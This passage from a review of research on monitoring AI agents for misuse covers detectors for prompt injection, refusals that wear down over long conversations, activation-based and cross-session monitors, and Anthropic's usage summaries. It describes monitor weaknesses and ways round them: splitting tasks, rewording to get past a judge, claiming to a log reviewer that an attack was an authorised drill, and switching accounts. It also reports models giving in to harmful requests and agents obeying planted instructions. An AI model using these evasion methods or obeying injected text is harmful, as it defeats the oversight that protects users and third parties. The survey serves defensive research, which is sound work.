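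The near-perfect scores came largely from accidental patterns in how researchers had made the data. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the harmless training runs but in under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless ones. Searching for those five phrases, which is signature detection in the narrowest sense, reached an AUC of 0.998, but an attacker could avoid detection by choosing different words.

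The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure. It also tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks. Detectors trained on normal runs might transfer better, since they have no attacks to memorise, but TraceAegis's poor result on ATBench suggests that they may not.

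One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to read the user's request and a list of the agent's actions, and to judge whether the latest action works towards something the user never asked for. The model isn't shown what the tools returned, so it never reads the injected text. Abbasi and colleagues did not train the monitor on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, its AUC was 0.856 on AgentDrift and 0.930 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure may be too high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on that benchmark.

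Good ranking again did not ensure useful alerts. Under its released rule, AlignmentCheck flags a run if it flags any step. With the open model, it caught 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs but also flagged 17% of the harmless ones, so its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs, and precision rose to 0.320. On AgentDrift, though, it flagged 31% of the harmless runs with the same commercial model, and precision was 0.054.

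Reading the actions instead of the injected text also produced fewer alerts for failed attacks. Many injections fail because the agent ignores them, and an operator may not want an alert for each one. The commercial model flagged 6% of the runs with failed attacks, and the open model flagged 21%. A detector trained on the words in AgentDojo runs flagged 31%, since it was mostly detecting that an injection was present. AlignmentCheck's good results still depend on an honest request, because it would not flag an agent that faithfully carried out a malicious one.

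## Monitors that judge what happens as a run unfolds

To catch malicious users as well as hijacked agents, a monitor can follow a conversation or agent run and judge whether it is turning into misuse.

### Refusals that wear down

An AI model that refuses a harmful request at first may give in later. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for help building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request whatever the first copy answered. A classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

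In the short version of the test, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, so each starting request branched into 2,048 conversations. The long version followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, each lasting until the model had replied 51 times.

| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
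| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Llama Guard rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe while the replies kept getting worse, so the user was not simply becoming more aggressive. The model's earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, may have encouraged further ones. But a message can pursue a harmful goal in innocent words, and the study could not separate the effects of repetition, length and earlier replies. Salmani and Lewis call the study a proof of concept, which is fair because it tested only two requests and used one automated judge.

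These results concern the models' own refusals. A monitor that checked every reply separately might still catch the unsafe ones, so the study doesn't show that a monitor has to read the history. Agents provide a better argument for that. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) considers agents that run commands on a computer. An agent's action on a script may be harmless at the time but become part of an attack if later steps write a harmful payload into the script or set it to run automatically.

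### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent runs to test both whether monitors notice misuse and when they notice it. It contains:

- 582 decomposition attacks and 583 harmless tasks with several steps
- 582 versions of the same attacks with harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 copies of attack runs that end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 runs with a planted instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947

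In the decomposition runs, Google's open model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up its tool results. In the injection runs, Gemma 4 continued recorded AgentDojo runs from around the point where the agent read the planted instruction.

Each harmful run has a harm window that opens at *E*, the message in which the agent first commits to something harmful, and closes at *O*<sub>exec</sub>, the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside this window. The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition attacks but only two for injections, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction usually does so at once.

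In the password-stealing run described earlier, the window lasts from message 25 to message 68. The phishing emails go out at message 32, the agent has collected the stolen passwords by message 44, and it logs in to the company's portal at message 51. A monitor that first raised the alarm at message 67 would still get full credit, even though much of the harm would already have been done.

### Judging the content or the action

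The benchmark compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with different instructions, and three used guard models, which are classifiers built to recognise harmful content. The table shows four of the general-purpose configurations, all running on Gemma 4. The timing figures use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: first flag in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in window |
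|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The whole history, for the overall intention of the tasks | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| The whole history, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.985 | 95% |
| Quotations picked from the history, for how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The second and third monitors are given the same history but asked different questions. Asking about the agent's current action instead of the content of the tasks made almost no difference on decomposition attacks, but it raised the AUC on injections from near chance to nearly perfect. With a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, the AUC rose similarly, from 0.69 to 0.99.

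The content monitor did so badly because the harmless injection runs also contain the planted instruction. It gave 63% of them the highest possible score, although the agent had ignored the instruction. Its AUC of 0.52 therefore means that it could not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, not that it overlooked the attacks.

The monitor that saw only the agent's current message still caught 78% of decomposition attacks, compared with 94% for the one that also saw the whole history. A single request in a decomposition attack may look innocent, but some of the agent's actions, such as logging in with a stolen password, look bad even without context. Monitors of ordinary chats lack this advantage because those chats contain no such actions.

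The guard models did about as well on decomposition as the simplest monitor in the table, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93. On injections, Llama Guard 4 dropped to 0.80 and Qwen3Guard to 0.63. These models classify content by topic and have no category for an agent that follows instructions its user never gave.

### Alarms that come early

Even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window in only half of the decomposition attacks. At most about 3% of harmful runs had a late first flag, so nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

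Part of this comes from how the benchmark scores timing. The content monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, one message before the window opened. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the monitor's scores on the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%.

They also examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's login details, which the definition of the window deliberately excludes. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was a mistake. Many operators would want an alarm when the phishing email is drafted, but honest and dishonest work look most alike during preparation.

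The 50% figure is also optimistic because it uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test runs. With a threshold set beforehand on separate harmless runs, the best monitor's share fell to 38%, and the share for the monitor that judged actions with the whole history fell from 43% to 21%.

The 10% limit on false alarms is also high when attacks are rare. With a 2% limit, the first three monitors in the table had a usable threshold in only one of six tests, because too many harmless runs received the top score.

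### Flags on runs that ended in refusal

AI models refuse many harmful requests, and monitors see those conversations too. To test how monitors handle refusals, Pramod and colleagues copied attack runs up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs on most models, although their thresholds were set to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless runs. The alarms came from the preparation before the refusal, and the monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself.

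The content monitor did worse, flagging 82% to 99% of these runs on nine of the ten models tested. Most models gave the refusal message a score above 8 out of 10. When an agent declines because a series of tasks looks like fraud, its refusal apparently makes the monitor more likely to flag the run as fraud.

Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did anything harmful. This makes sense if the alarm is meant to stop the agent. But if it is meant to find people who are trying to misuse the agent, a refused attempt is useful evidence, especially against someone as persistent as the simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment.

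### Synthetic runs and machine-made labels

All these results depend on artificial data. A single model wrote every continuation and simulated the tools, and it had access to the attacker's goal while writing the decomposition runs. It sometimes acted on that goal before the user asked for the decisive step. Hiding the goal from the model in a trial with 50 attack runs barely changed one monitor's results, but other clues may remain.

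Claude Opus 5 chose the message where each decomposition window opened. A model from another company chose the same message in 27 of 40 runs, and most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful decomposition runs. Those runs count towards the AUC but not the timing figures.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. In a small trial, a language model reworded the text around the agent's actions to try to get past the monitor. It got past the action monitor, set at its normal threshold, in none of 40 injection runs and one of 40 decomposition runs. But the model could not change the actions themselves, which a real attacker could do. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with another benchmark, SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the adversary and chooses its own actions.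 A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the 40 attacks in that benchmark.

### Damage, or a sign of damage to come

A monitor that judges actions is closer to Matzinger's danger model than one that looks for forbidden words or unusual tool calls, because it evaluates what the agent is doing to somebody. Whether it detects damage or only predicts it depends on how far the run has gone. When the agent in the password-stealing run announces that it will send the phishing email, nobody has lost anything yet. When employees' passwords appear in the tool results, the theft has happened, and those results are the closest counterpart to the contents of a burst cell.

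Pramod and colleagues start the window at the announcement because an alarm at that point can still prevent the action. Most of what their monitors detect is therefore a sign of coming damage. A finished phishing email could loosely count as a damage signal, because it is part of the means of doing harm, but it is weaker evidence than a stolen password.

Waiting for stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but it is riskier when the harm can't be undone. The body can lose some skin cells before it responds because it grows new ones, but nobody can recall stolen data once an agent has emailed it to an attacker. In a typical injection run, the agent makes the tool call immediately after deciding to, so a monitor that reads the record afterwards is too late to stop it.

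The alternative is to hold the tool call until the monitor finishes. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes ToolSafe, a defence that checks each call and blocks unsafe ones before they run. Checking every call slows the agent down, so an operator might hold only calls that are hard to reverse, such as payments, outgoing email and deletions. Asking the user to confirm would stop many injections but not a decomposition attack, because there the user is the attacker.

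### Shifts inside the model

A monitor can also look for trouble in the agent's internal state before it acts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, present a system called DART that does this. Each time the agent receives a message or tool result, DART reads the model's activations and measures how far they have moved in a direction associated with harmful runs. It adds up these movements:

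$$A_t=\sum_{i\le t}(h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list of activations before item *i* arrives, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, and *u* is the direction learned from 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs. DART raises an alarm when the total, *A*<sub>t</sub>, passes a threshold.

The intermediate states cancel out, so the total depends only on the model's starting and current states. It is equivalent to applying an activation probe to the overall change between them. Because the starting state stays fixed, an attacker cannot make a slow shift look normal, as they could with the self-updating profiles in NIST's *Guide*. The individual steps still help identify the message or tool result that contributed most.

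Harmless runs also drift, for example as they get longer or when a tool result follows a user's message. DART therefore removes from *u* the average harmless shift and the main ways in which harmless shifts vary. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants one or two harmful instructions in an otherwise normal run, this correction raised the share of attacks caught from between 7% and 40%, depending on the model, to between 60% and 85%. There were no false alarms, but with only 40 harmless runs per model, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% could still produce none.

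MT-AgentRisk, the other main benchmark, consists of decomposition attacks. DART caught all of them on all six models tested, with an average false-positive rate of 12%. After an alarm, DART quotes the suspicious item to the agent and reminds it not to act on that item. The average success rate of attacks fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. The agent also completed fewer harmless MT-AgentRisk runs without refusing (85%, down from 93%).

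An attack counted as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal. On ASEval, this would include attacks where the agent ignored the planted instruction and finished the user's task, so the 52% may be too high. But the reminder clearly has limits. Every remaining successful attack on MT-AgentRisk had set off the alarm, and on Qwen3-32B more than half still succeeded.

In separate tests with a single planted instruction, the reminder sometimes made attacks more likely to succeed. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues think that smaller models treat the quoted instruction as a new command and follow it. Replacing the suspicious text with a note that it had been withheld cut the rate to zero, but in other tests withholding text often kept the agent from finishing the user's task.

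DART may be detecting planted commands rather than harmfulness, and it does not detect damage. In a check on Qwen3-8B, a direction learned from injections flagged every malicious planted instruction, but also 98% of harmless instructions presented in the same way. It flagged no long harmless passages without an instruction. The direction mostly detected planted commands, which makes it closer to a signature.

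Performance was also weak when the agent chose the unsafe act on its own, with no planted instruction or split-up task. The AUC was then 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models. DART's practical advantage is speed, since it adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, but it requires access to the model's activations.

### A model that examines the conversation before replying

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train the model that answers the user to look for signs of manipulation first. TRACE is therefore not a separate monitor, but it tackles the same problem of harmful intent that develops over several turns. Before each reply, the model does the following:

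1. It lists any manipulation cues in the conversation so far, from a set of 11. Examples are gradual escalation, splitting up a task, and claiming to be an authority.
2. It makes the best case that the user's intent is innocent and the best case that it is harmful, and scores how plausible each one is.
3. It rates the conversation from 1 (harmless) to 5 (openly harmful).
4. It then answers normally, answers with caution or declines, depending on the rating.

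Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but innocent. The average success rate across seven methods of multi-turn attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%; it was 31.4% with the best competing defence. The two methods absent from the training data succeeded about 20% of the time. The same training reduced the rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

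The second step is meant to keep the model from refusing every sensitive question, and the training as a whole seems to have achieved this. TRACE fully answered 93.3% of innocent prompts that sound dangerous, about the same as the original model, while the competing defence that best resisted attacks answered only 53.1%. But these tests use single prompts, so they do not show how often TRACE would wrongly refuse an innocent user late in a long conversation about a sensitive subject.

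TRACE found at least one cue in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh. The increase is consistent with evidence building up over time, but it probably overstates the effect because some attack methods stop as soon as they succeed. The conversations that reach a seventh turn are therefore disproportionately those in which the model was already resisting.

The cues describe known ways of manipulating a model, so TRACE relies on signatures in the broad sense, even though it reads the whole conversation. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could find methods the cues don't cover, or avoid the cues if they know them. An attacker might also inject instructions that manipulate the model's written assessment, and TRACE has no second system to detect this.

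## Monitors that follow one user across many sessions

A monitor that reads only the current conversation can't see what the user asked in earlier ones. Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task across sessions. They divided two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into parts and gave the same parts to nine models in three ways. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist for the finished product. With all the parts in one prompt, 18.7% of attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 26% when the parts came one at a time in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Refusals became rarer as the success rate rose. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably easier to misuse across sessions.

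Three recent monitors keep information from one session to the next. One keeps the user's most suspicious prompts, another the messages that depart from the agent's policy, and the third a list of what the user has obtained.

### A buffer of suspicious prompts

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wanted test questions for which an attacker would need a well-guarded model. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite exam questions about hazardous knowledge into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if strong models without safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. They kept about 1% of the 4,800 candidates, including 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model got 50.6% right by splitting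 the questions into parts, asking GPT-5 about the parts and combining the answers.

The pieces are hard to recognise individually. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of the guard model in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, had an AUC of 0.60 on them, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUC on the pieces to 0.76.

An obvious remedy is to show the classifier the user's last few dozen prompts, but an attacker who asks enough harmless questions in between will push the harmful ones out of view. Brown and colleagues therefore select prompts by how suspicious they are:

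1. The trained classifier gives every prompt a harm score.
2. The monitor keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads this buffer, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and decides whether the user is misusing the service.
4. If it decides that they are, the service refuses their later requests.

The buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard made the final decision, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, made it. Reading a history apparently takes more reasoning ability than scoring a single prompt.

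Harmless filler can no longer empty the monitor's memory, but it still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier in the study. One likely reason is that anyone's 30 worst prompts look worse when the monitor picks them from 400 than from 40. A threshold low enough to catch an attacker who uses a lot of filler will therefore also catch some innocent heavy users.

The simulated users differed from real ones in two ways. The innocent ones asked pieces of hazardous-knowledge questions that models are willing to answer, which makes them harder to recognise as innocent than most real customers. The team also drew each user's prompts at random, so the test measures whether a judge can recognise a suspicious mixture of questions more than whether it can piece together one plan.

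### A memory of departures from policy

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of attacks that spread over many sessions with an agent. Each scenario gives the agent one of seven roles, such as customer support, and a short policy that defines what counts as a violation. Each of the two sets of 54 scenarios contains 26 attacks, 14 plainly innocent scenarios, and 14 innocent scenarios that are structured like attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more.

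In the first set, every attack includes at least one session that looks bad on its own. For the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded those sessions, with up to six attempts at each, to get them past a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge. The new wording had to keep the details that link the sessions, such as file names and web addresses. Afterwards, 12 of the 26 attacks contained no session that the judge would flag.

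The table compares three monitors, all using Sonnet 4.6 to make the decision. The innocent scenarios are the same in both sets.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, reworded set | Plainly innocent scenarios flagged | Innocent lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of the user's messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
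| A ranked memory of up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first two monitors lost about half of their recall on the reworded attacks. The full-log reader's loss is surprising because it received every message and never used more than 15% of the model's context window. It caught five of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed. But it missed six that the session-by-session judge still caught, probably because one bad session counts for little among dozens that look like authorised work.

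The ranked memory also lost recall, but less. To set it up, a language model writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy, and the program converts them into embeddings. It then calculates their mean, *μ*, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how they vary. Each new message, with embedding *x*, gets a surprise score:

$$s(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The score increases with the message's distance from the compliant examples, and distance counts for more in directions where those examples vary little. A message enters the memory only if its score passes a threshold. When the memory is full, the program merges similar entries. The judge then reads the remaining messages, starting with the highest-ranked.

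The filter is an anomaly detector, but its definition of normal use comes from a written policy, not past traffic. As with DART, an attacker cannot gradually shift this definition.

Azarafrooz attributes the better result to the memory's limited size, which keeps the mass of harmless messages away from the judge. But the attack scenarios contained only 22 to 40 messages each, so a memory of 50 never filled up. The improvement must have come from the surprise threshold, the ranking, or the judge's instructions, which were different for this monitor. The paper does not establish how much the instructions contributed.

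The sample of 26 is also too small to rank the monitors with confidence. A lead of 19 to 14 could be partly luck, and Azarafrooz warns that the uncertainty ranges overlap. The judge and the rewriter both came from the Claude family, so another company's model might have reacted differently to the rewording. The rewriter also practised only against the session-by-session judge. An attacker who practised against the memory would try to make each message sound closer to the policy.

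Attackers can target a monitor that reads old sessions. In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the attacker ends by telling whoever reviews the log that everything so far was an authorised drill. If the monitor withdraws its alarm for this reason, the benchmark counts the attack as missed, since nothing in the log can confirm the claim.

### A checklist of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's own monitor, Magnet, disregards what the user asked for and reads only what the model produced. Experts first break each kind of attack down into the components it requires. After every session, a language model goes through this list and answers yes or no for each component, which gives a row of ones and zeros, *v*<sub>j</sub>, for session *j*. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR:

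$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

An entry in the inventory *V* is therefore 1 if any session produced that component. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of the components of any one attack. Here is how it would handle the phishing kit from the earlier example, with a list of only three components:

| Session | What the model produced | Login page | Email | Password collection | Kit so far |
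|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A login page for a "site migration" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | A soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | A second version of the page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | A password reminder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | Code that stores what visitors type | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

If the threshold is 60%, Magnet raises the alarm after session 4, but a web developer working for a client could easily reach that threshold too. If the threshold is 100%, it raises the alarm only after session 5, when the attacker already has everything.

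Repeated sessions and harmless ones add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker cannot use them to push earlier entries out. But mistaken entries also stay in it forever. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each component as present in 1% of harmless sessions, independently of the others. After 100 sessions, an innocent user would have a 70% chance of having at least two of the three components and a 25% chance of having all three. The operator could let entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier entries to expire before continuing.

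Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages fit a test with 168 attacks, of which the monitors found 75, 121 and 126. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining sessions, and Magnet's method of combining them found only five more attacks. Its precision implies it also flagged about six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The false-positive rate could be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer failed attacks.

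The compressed-history monitor keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the components on the list. An attacker can weaken it by flooding the history with duplicates. When Isak and Dressman copied one session's messages 25 times, its recall fell from 59% to 43%. Adding harmless sessions to dilute the attack had little effect on any of the monitors, although Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that dilution also weakens the compressed-history monitor.

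Even the results on duplicates are uneven. With 15 copies, the compressed-history monitor found 71% of the attacks and Magnet found 62%. Duplicates should not affect Magnet, yet its recall varied between 62% and 73%. This suggests that the language model's output on the same material varies from one run to the next. The 11-point range is larger than Magnet's three-point lead in the main test.

Isak and Dressman present this rival approach as the one used in CSTM-Bench, but Azarafrooz's memory works differently. It selects messages for their distance from a policy instead of their similarity to known components, and it merges similar entries when full, so duplicates should take up fewer places. Nobody has compared Magnet with that memory on the same data.

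Magnet is a signature detector that matches an account's history rather than a piece of text. Isak and Dressman concede the resemblance, writing that an expert-written list works well on known attacks but cannot by itself recognise a new kind. A complete inventory is also a damage signal, since it shows that one user has assembled the means to do harm. Magnet's matches are informative only in combination, because login pages and reminder emails are common in normal traffic. A single match can be informative for the microbial patterns that Janeway described, which rarely occur in healthy tissue.

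### Prompts or outputs

Azarafrooz and Isak and Dressman disagree about where a monitor should look. Azarafrooz argues for prompts, using a theorem from information theory called the data-processing inequality. An attacker's goal *G* shapes the prompts *P*, the prompts determine what the agent executes, *E*, and the execution leaves a log, *L*. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it, then

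$$I(G;P)\;\ge\;I(G;E)\;\ge\;I(G;L)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Later stages can lose information about the goal but cannot add any, so the prompts must reveal at least as much as anything that comes after them.

The theorem is correct for a perfect reader, but Azarafrooz's own experiment shows that real monitors fall far short of that. Both the session-by-session judge and the full-log reader lost about half of their recall when the prompts were reworded, even though the new prompts still contained the file names and addresses that tied the sessions together. A monitor may do better with a source that contains less information if that information is easier to recognise.

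The assumption about the stages can also fail when the execution contains information that the prompt lacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program that the user wrote earlier on another computer. The prompt reveals almost nothing, but the agent's actions may reveal the whole plan, because the user's goal also shaped the program.

Isak and Dressman argue that prompts are too easy to disguise. Anyone can claim to be a student doing research, but an attacker who wants a working login page still has to get the model to produce one. Reading outputs is also more useful to an operator who wants to limit harm, since two users can send the same prompts and only one may get what they asked for.

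Attackers can disguise outputs too, however. Some attacks on Anthropic's classifiers had the model reply in code, although such disguises tended to make its answers worse. Isak and Dressman did not test disguised outputs, because their attackers did not try to avoid Magnet. They also did not test a version of Magnet that reads prompts, so their results do not show how much of its performance comes from reading outputs.

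Intent is also hard to infer from outputs alone. A criminal and a web developer may receive identical login pages, but the developer's prompt might explain how their purposes differ. A monitor that reads both prompts and outputs has at least as much information as one that reads only prompts or only outputs. Isak and Dressman recommend scoring intent and capability separately, so that an attacker who disguises one does not automatically defeat the score for the other.

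### One person with many accounts

All three monitors depend on the operator knowing which sessions belong to the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but note that each new account takes effort and may require another payment method, and that switching may itself look unusual. They suggest that AI companies could eventually rely on the identity checks that banks already have to make. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts by payment method, device or network address.

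Some attackers can get the extra accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network reselling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, such networks also spread their traffic over other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic has less direct control over who opens an account.

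A monitor can try to link requests by their content instead. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion. If a request scores high, or if its group contains enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic skips this step, so most users notice no delay.

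The team tested the method on hacking tasks that one program had divided among several agents. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the method caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks, at false-positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. A standard monitor caught 75.0% at a false-positive rate of 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the method caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. Real traffic probably contains far more harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the team states that the method does not solve the problem.

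Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that rewording requests could scatter one attack over several groups, so the team let a request belong to more than one group. Grouping requests also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, even when the attacker changed accounts, because people who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variants of the same prompt.

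*TwinGate* (2026) describes another defence for traffic without reliable user identities. The defence compares each request with earlier ones that seem to serve the same purpose, and it beat three other monitors in the paper's own tests. It did much worse in the tests in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, where the innocent users requested the same components as the attackers. TwinGate stopped none of those attacks when its threshold was set to keep false alarms low.

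The same study tested what amounts to a perfect version of Magnet, which always identified exactly which component a request would supply. When it kept a separate inventory for each account, attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded. When it kept one inventory for all users together, no attack succeeded, but the monitor also blocked about 22% of the innocent requests for those components. Both problems arose because the monitor had no information about who would put the answers together.

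The study uses the data-processing inequality to show that better analysis cannot fill this gap. If the record of requests looks the same whether one person or five people are behind it, anything calculated from that record, including the model's replies, will also look the same. The operator needs information from outside the record, such as a verified identity, a payment or an established reputation.

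This information helps more when innocent users have established accounts. In one calculation, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of innocent requests for the same components if those requests also came from new accounts, but only 0.8% if they came from established ones. Even the lower figure holds only if the attacker gives up after one refusal. Retrying with a different account removed most of the protection, so limiting new accounts or retries may help more than a better classifier.

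### The cost to privacy

Stricter identity checks would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no suitable documents, and others have good reasons to ask a medical or legal question anonymously. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* mentions privacy-preserving credentials as one option. In principle, these could let people prove, without revealing who they are, that they have not already opened an account.

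Some accounts also have more than one user. If a company serves thousands of customers through a single account, a monitor like Magnet would combine all their sessions, and the inventory could soon contain every component of a phishing kit even though no customer had more than one. To prevent this, the company would have to pass on some identifier for each customer, which gives the AI developer more information about people who may not know they are using its model.

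The three designs also differ in what the operator has to store. The buffer and the ranked memory store the text of messages and are designed to keep the ones that make a user look worst. Magnet needs only a row of ones and zeros, which would reveal much less in a leak and might be acceptable to customers who do not want their conversations stored. But an entry showing that someone has obtained a phishing email is still sensitive, and without the original text neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether it is correct.

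## Misuse found in live traffic by AI companies

Researchers tested most of the monitors described so far on simulated users. AI companies also publish accounts of misuse by real people. These accounts show what attackers do outside a benchmark, and sometimes how the company noticed the misuse, but they rarely include error rates.

### Summaries of a user's whole activity

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. The company expected some kinds of misuse, such as spam and fraud, but thought that others might become apparent only after the release. Some would also be invisible in any single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by producing fake clicks. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring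 computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for both kinds of problem:

1. A language model reads each prompt together with Claude's response, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and condenses them into a few hundred tokens. This summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects in the real world.
2. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report discusses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
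3. The model also grades the activity for harm, using written guidance that gives examples for each grade. The grade determines which reports a person reads.
4. If the reviewer agrees that a report suggests a violation, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other prompts. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if this confirms the violation.

Ordinary classifiers score each interaction separately, and the monitor then counts a user's harmful interactions. For a click farm that count could be zero, even though the usage report would show the same pointless click hundreds of times. The random sample in the last step is a sensible precaution, because the model chooses the citations and may favor ones that support its conclusion.

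The research prototypes of cross-session memory keep selected messages or a checklist, whereas this method keeps a short summary of everything. However, a summary may omit a detail that links two sessions, such as a file name.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both real traffic and the company's test attacks. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, a report based on 200 interactions would rely on about eight summaries that were not accurate enough. If one of these makes an innocent user look guilty, the reviewer can find the mistake by reading the original. If a summary leaves out something harmful, the report may look innocent and nobody will open the original.

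The evidence on the usage reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable and say they measured precision and recall against reviewers' judgements, but publish no figures.

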